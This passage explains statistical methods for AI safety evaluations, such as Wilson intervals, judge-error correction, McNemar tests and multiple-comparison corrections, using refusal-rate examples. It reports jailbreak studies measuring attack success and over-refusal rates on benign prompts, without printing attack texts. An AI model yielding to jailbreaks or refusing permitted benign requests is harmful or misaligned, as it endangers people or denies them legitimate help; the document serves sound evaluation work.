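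Qiu instead scores each problem from its 16 responses and then averages the scores, which gives every problem equal weight and makes the number of problems the starting point for n. The Wilson formula doesn't apply directly to these scores because they are no longer simple successes or failures. An evaluator can calculate the standard error of the average from the spread of the scores, convert it to an effective sample size, and use that as n in the Wilson formula. If every response is a refusal, the conversion fails and n should be the number of prompts.

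Taking a majority vote gives each prompt a single label, so prompts can be counted as usual, but it changes what the rate measures. If a model refuses each harmful prompt 80% of the time, a majority of five responses will be refusals for about 94% of prompts. A reader could mistake that for a 94% refusal rate, although one response in five is harmful.

*The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that single-response labels agreed with labels based on several responses 92.4% of the time. On 200 prompts, that would mean about 15 disagreements. A single response is therefore weak evidence that a particular prompt is safe, but one random response per prompt still gives an unbiased estimate of the average refusal rate.

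Counting the prompts on which any attempt succeeds also measures success within a set number of attempts rather than on a single attempt. Neuwinger and colleagues inserted each of 200 harmful requests into ten jailbreak texts, which are meant to get around a model's safety training. The first text produced a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B for 20% of the requests, and at least one of the ten did so for 60%. The Wilson interval for the rate of success within ten attempts, with n = 200, is 53.1% to 66.5%, close to their bootstrap interval of 53.5% to 67.0%.

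One test can repeat measurements in several ways. In *TRUSTMI*, Lasnier, Froger and colleagues (2026) adjusted models' internal activations to make them trust users more or less. They sampled two replies to each of 200 test conversations, and a judge compared replies from the adjusted and unadjusted models in both orders. The dataset's conversations came from 90 basic scenarios. A win rate from this test should have an n of at most 200, and the effective sample size could be lower if conversations from the same scenario have similar results.

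### Correcting for judge errors

A judge can make two kinds of mistake. Its sensitivity, Se, is the share of true refusals that it labels as refusals, and its specificity, Sp, is the share of true answers that it labels as answers. If the true refusal rate is R, the judge reports a rate of

Se × R + (1 − Sp) × (1 − R)

Solving for R gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

R = (observed rate + Sp − 1)/(Se + Sp − 1)

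Suppose the judge in the running example has a sensitivity of 0.97 and a specificity of 0.95. The corrected refusal rate is (0.94 − 0.05)/0.92, or 96.7%. About 6 of the 12 apparent failures were refusals that the judge misread.

The uncorrected Wilson interval ends at 96.5%, below the corrected rate. Applying the same correction to both Wilson limits gives 92.2% to 99.5%. More prompts would make the uncorrected interval more misleading. With 20,000 prompts and the same observed rate, it would run from 93.7% to 94.3%, still centred on the wrong value, because the Wilson formula uses only k and n and doesn't account for the judge's errors.

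Sensitivity matters much more than specificity when a model refuses nearly everything, because there are many more refusals to mislabel. At an observed refusal rate of 94%, raising the sensitivity from 0.97 to 0.99 lowers the corrected rate from 96.7% to 94.7%. Lowering the specificity from 0.95 to 0.80 instead reduces it only to 96.1%. A judge with perfect sensitivity and a specificity of 0.80 would make the model look safer than it is, since the true rate would be 92.5%.

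The evaluator must estimate both error rates by comparing the judge with careful human labels. If the judge identified 97 of 100 human-labeled refusals, the Wilson interval for its sensitivity would be 91.5% to 99.0%. This uncertainty adds almost as much variance to the corrected rate as the choice of 200 prompts does, so treating 0.97 as exact would make the corrected interval too narrow. The corrected rate can also exceed 100%, as it would here if the sensitivity were only 0.915. That would suggest that the assumed error rates don't fit the data.

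Agreement between two model judges can't replace human labels, because both may be wrong, but low agreement can reveal a problem. Neuwinger and colleagues had a second set of judges label 5,000 responses and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.90 for refusals of benign prompts but only 0.40 to 0.46 for unsafe answers to harmful ones. The judges disagreed mostly because the main judge was stricter and counted partial or dual-use answers as unsafe.

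The paper's main conclusions mostly held when the judge changed, although the size of the effects varied. For models without the extra safety training, translation raised attack success in three cases, by 4.1 to 5.7 percentage points with the main judge and by 3.5 to 10.5 points with one of the alternatives. Ma and colleagues also repeated their safety comparison with five more judges. Using several judges is a useful check on a ranking, but it doesn't establish the true refusal rate.

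Prompts can also be mislabeled. Neuwinger and colleagues found that native and fluent speakers agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "benign" ones. They note that their over-refusal rates may therefore be too high. In the running example, the model refuses 25 of 250 benign prompts. If 10 of those 25 were actually harmful, its over-refusal rate would be 15 of 240, or 6.3%, which is below the original Wilson interval of 6.9% to 14.3%.

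### Comparing two models

Suppose a second model refuses 176 of 200 harmful prompts, or 88.0%. Its Wilson interval is 82.8% to 91.8%, which overlaps the first model's interval of 89.8% to 96.5%. Newcombe's square-and-add rule gives an interval for the difference of 0.3 to 11.8 percentage points. This excludes zero, so the overlap does not show that the models could be equally safe.

The overlap test is too strict because, like endpoint substitution, it adds the two margins of error directly. The first interval extends 4.2 points below its rate and the second 3.8 points above, so the intervals would separate only if the difference were more than 8.0 points. Taking the square root of the sum of the squared margins gives 5.7 points instead. Intervals that don't overlap indicate a difference, but when they overlap, the rates may or may not differ.

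For the difference between two independent rates, Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual normal interval has coverage far below the nominal level in small samples. They recommend Beta draws instead, which give about a 98% probability that the first model in this example has the higher true refusal rate. They acknowledge that Newcombe's interval is also better than the normal one. It is available in statsmodels through the function `confint_proportions_2indep`, although they describe it as unavailable in standard libraries.

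These methods assume separate prompt sets. Evaluators usually give both models the same prompts, and then the useful information is in the prompts on which the models differ. Let b be the number that only the first model refuses and c the number that only the second refuses. The difference in refusal rates is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

√[b + c − (b − c)²/n]/n

McNemar's test uses the same two counts. If the models have equal refusal rates, a prompt on which they differ is equally likely to be refused by either one, so the test treats each such prompt as a fair coin flip. The table shows three ways to get the same totals, 188 and 176.

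| Only the first model refuses | Only the second refuses | 95% interval for the difference | Exact McNemar p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 11 | 0.3 to 11.7 points | 0.058 |
| 14 | 2 | 2.2 to 9.8 points | 0.004 |
| 12 | 0 | 2.7 to 9.3 points | 0.0005 |

The first row is roughly what would happen if the models' failures were unrelated. The normal interval narrowly excludes zero, but the exact test is not quite significant at the 5% level, so the evidence is borderline. In the other rows, the models mostly fail on the same prompts, and the evidence for a difference is much stronger. Readers can't tell these cases apart if an evaluator publishes only the two totals.

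The intervals in the table rely on a normal approximation, which is inaccurate when b and c are small. A paired bootstrap, which resamples prompts and keeps both models' results on each prompt together, has the same problem. In simulations of paired evaluations, Bowyer and colleagues found that all the non-Bayesian methods they tested had poor coverage in small samples. They prefer a Bayesian model that includes the correlation between the two models' results, but consider independent Beta draws a reasonable, simpler alternative.

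If the prompts come from templates, the bootstrap should resample templates. Neuwinger and colleagues resampled families of prompts when they measured the effect of jailbreak texts. The texts raised attack success by 18.0 percentage points for Apertus-8B (interval 13.8 to 22.1). For Olmo-3-7B, the change was −2.6 points (interval −7.1 to 2.0), so the direction of the effect is uncertain.

Their comparison of localized and translated prompts shows how much the choice of unit matters. They calculated one difference per language and resampled the languages. On HarmBench, localized prompts raised Apertus-8B's attack success by 2.3 points, with an interval from 1.3 to 3.2. On prompts derived from WildGuardMix, another safety dataset, localized prompts lowered it by 1.9 points, with an interval from 1.0 to 2.6. Each result may hold across languages for its own seeds, but neither interval includes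 the variation from choosing different seeds. A claim about localized prompts in general would need to include it.

### Many subgroups

The more categories an evaluator calculates separate intervals for, the more likely it is that at least one interval misses its true rate. With independent 95% intervals for 14 harm categories, that chance is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%. Each interval is still valid on its own, but the 95% coverage doesn't hold if a reader picks the category because its rate is the most extreme.

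Small categories make this worse. Suppose a model has a true refusal rate of 94% in all 14 categories and the evaluator tests 14 prompts in each. About half the time, the worst category will have an observed refusal rate of 79% or lower. The evaluator could easily report a weakness in that category that doesn't exist.

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of intervals. For 14 categories, each interval allows a 0.36% chance of error instead of 5%, so z rises from 1.96 to 2.91. A category with 13 refusals in 14 prompts then has a Wilson interval from 54.0% to 99.3%, compared with 68.5% to 98.7% without the correction. Both intervals are too wide to support much of a conclusion about the category, so adding prompts may be more useful than applying the correction.

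Comparing every pair of the 19 models in *RefusalBench* takes 171 tests. If all the models had the same true refusal rate, testing at the 5% level would produce between eight and nine false differences on average.

Neuwinger and colleagues use Holm's method, which controls the same overall error rate as Bonferroni but finds real differences more often. With seven tests, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/7, the next with 0.05/6, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. After this correction, their main test found a significant difference between localized and translated prompts for six of seven models on HarmBench. An evaluator who planned to examine one particular category before seeing the results doesn't need to correct for the others.

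### Hand-picked prompts

All these corrections assume that the prompts, or at least their templates, represent some larger population. That population is hard to define when someone picked the prompts because they seemed interesting, severe or likely to cause trouble. Another researcher following the same instructions might choose prompts that are much easier or harder, and the Wilson interval doesn't account for that variation.

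Selecting prompts by a model's past behaviour introduces a further bias. Suppose a model has a 94% chance of refusing each of 1,000 harmful prompts, and an evaluator keeps only the 60 or so that it answered. If the evaluator tests the same model again with fresh random responses, it will refuse about 56 of those 60. Its refusal rate on these prompts rises from 0 to about 94% without any change in the model, because the evaluator kept only the prompts it happened to answer the first time. A developer who made a safety change between the two tests could mistake the rise for a large benefit of that change.

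If the evaluator cares only about a fixed list of prompts and tests all of them, the choice of prompts adds no sampling error, and the only randomness comes from the model's responses and the judge. If the test includes a random part of the list, the interval should be narrower than usual. For example, 188 refusals in a random 200 of HarmBench's 400 prompts give an interval of about 91.2% to 95.9% for the refusal rate on the full list. Qiu found that leaving out such finite-population corrections caused errors of 13% to 35% in the predicted effect of using fewer sources.

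When prompts are hand-picked and there is no clear population, the count describes only those prompts. An evaluator can report the Wilson interval next to it to show how much a count of that size would vary under random sampling, but should state that the interval is not a 95% confidence interval for the model's refusal rate on other harmful prompts.
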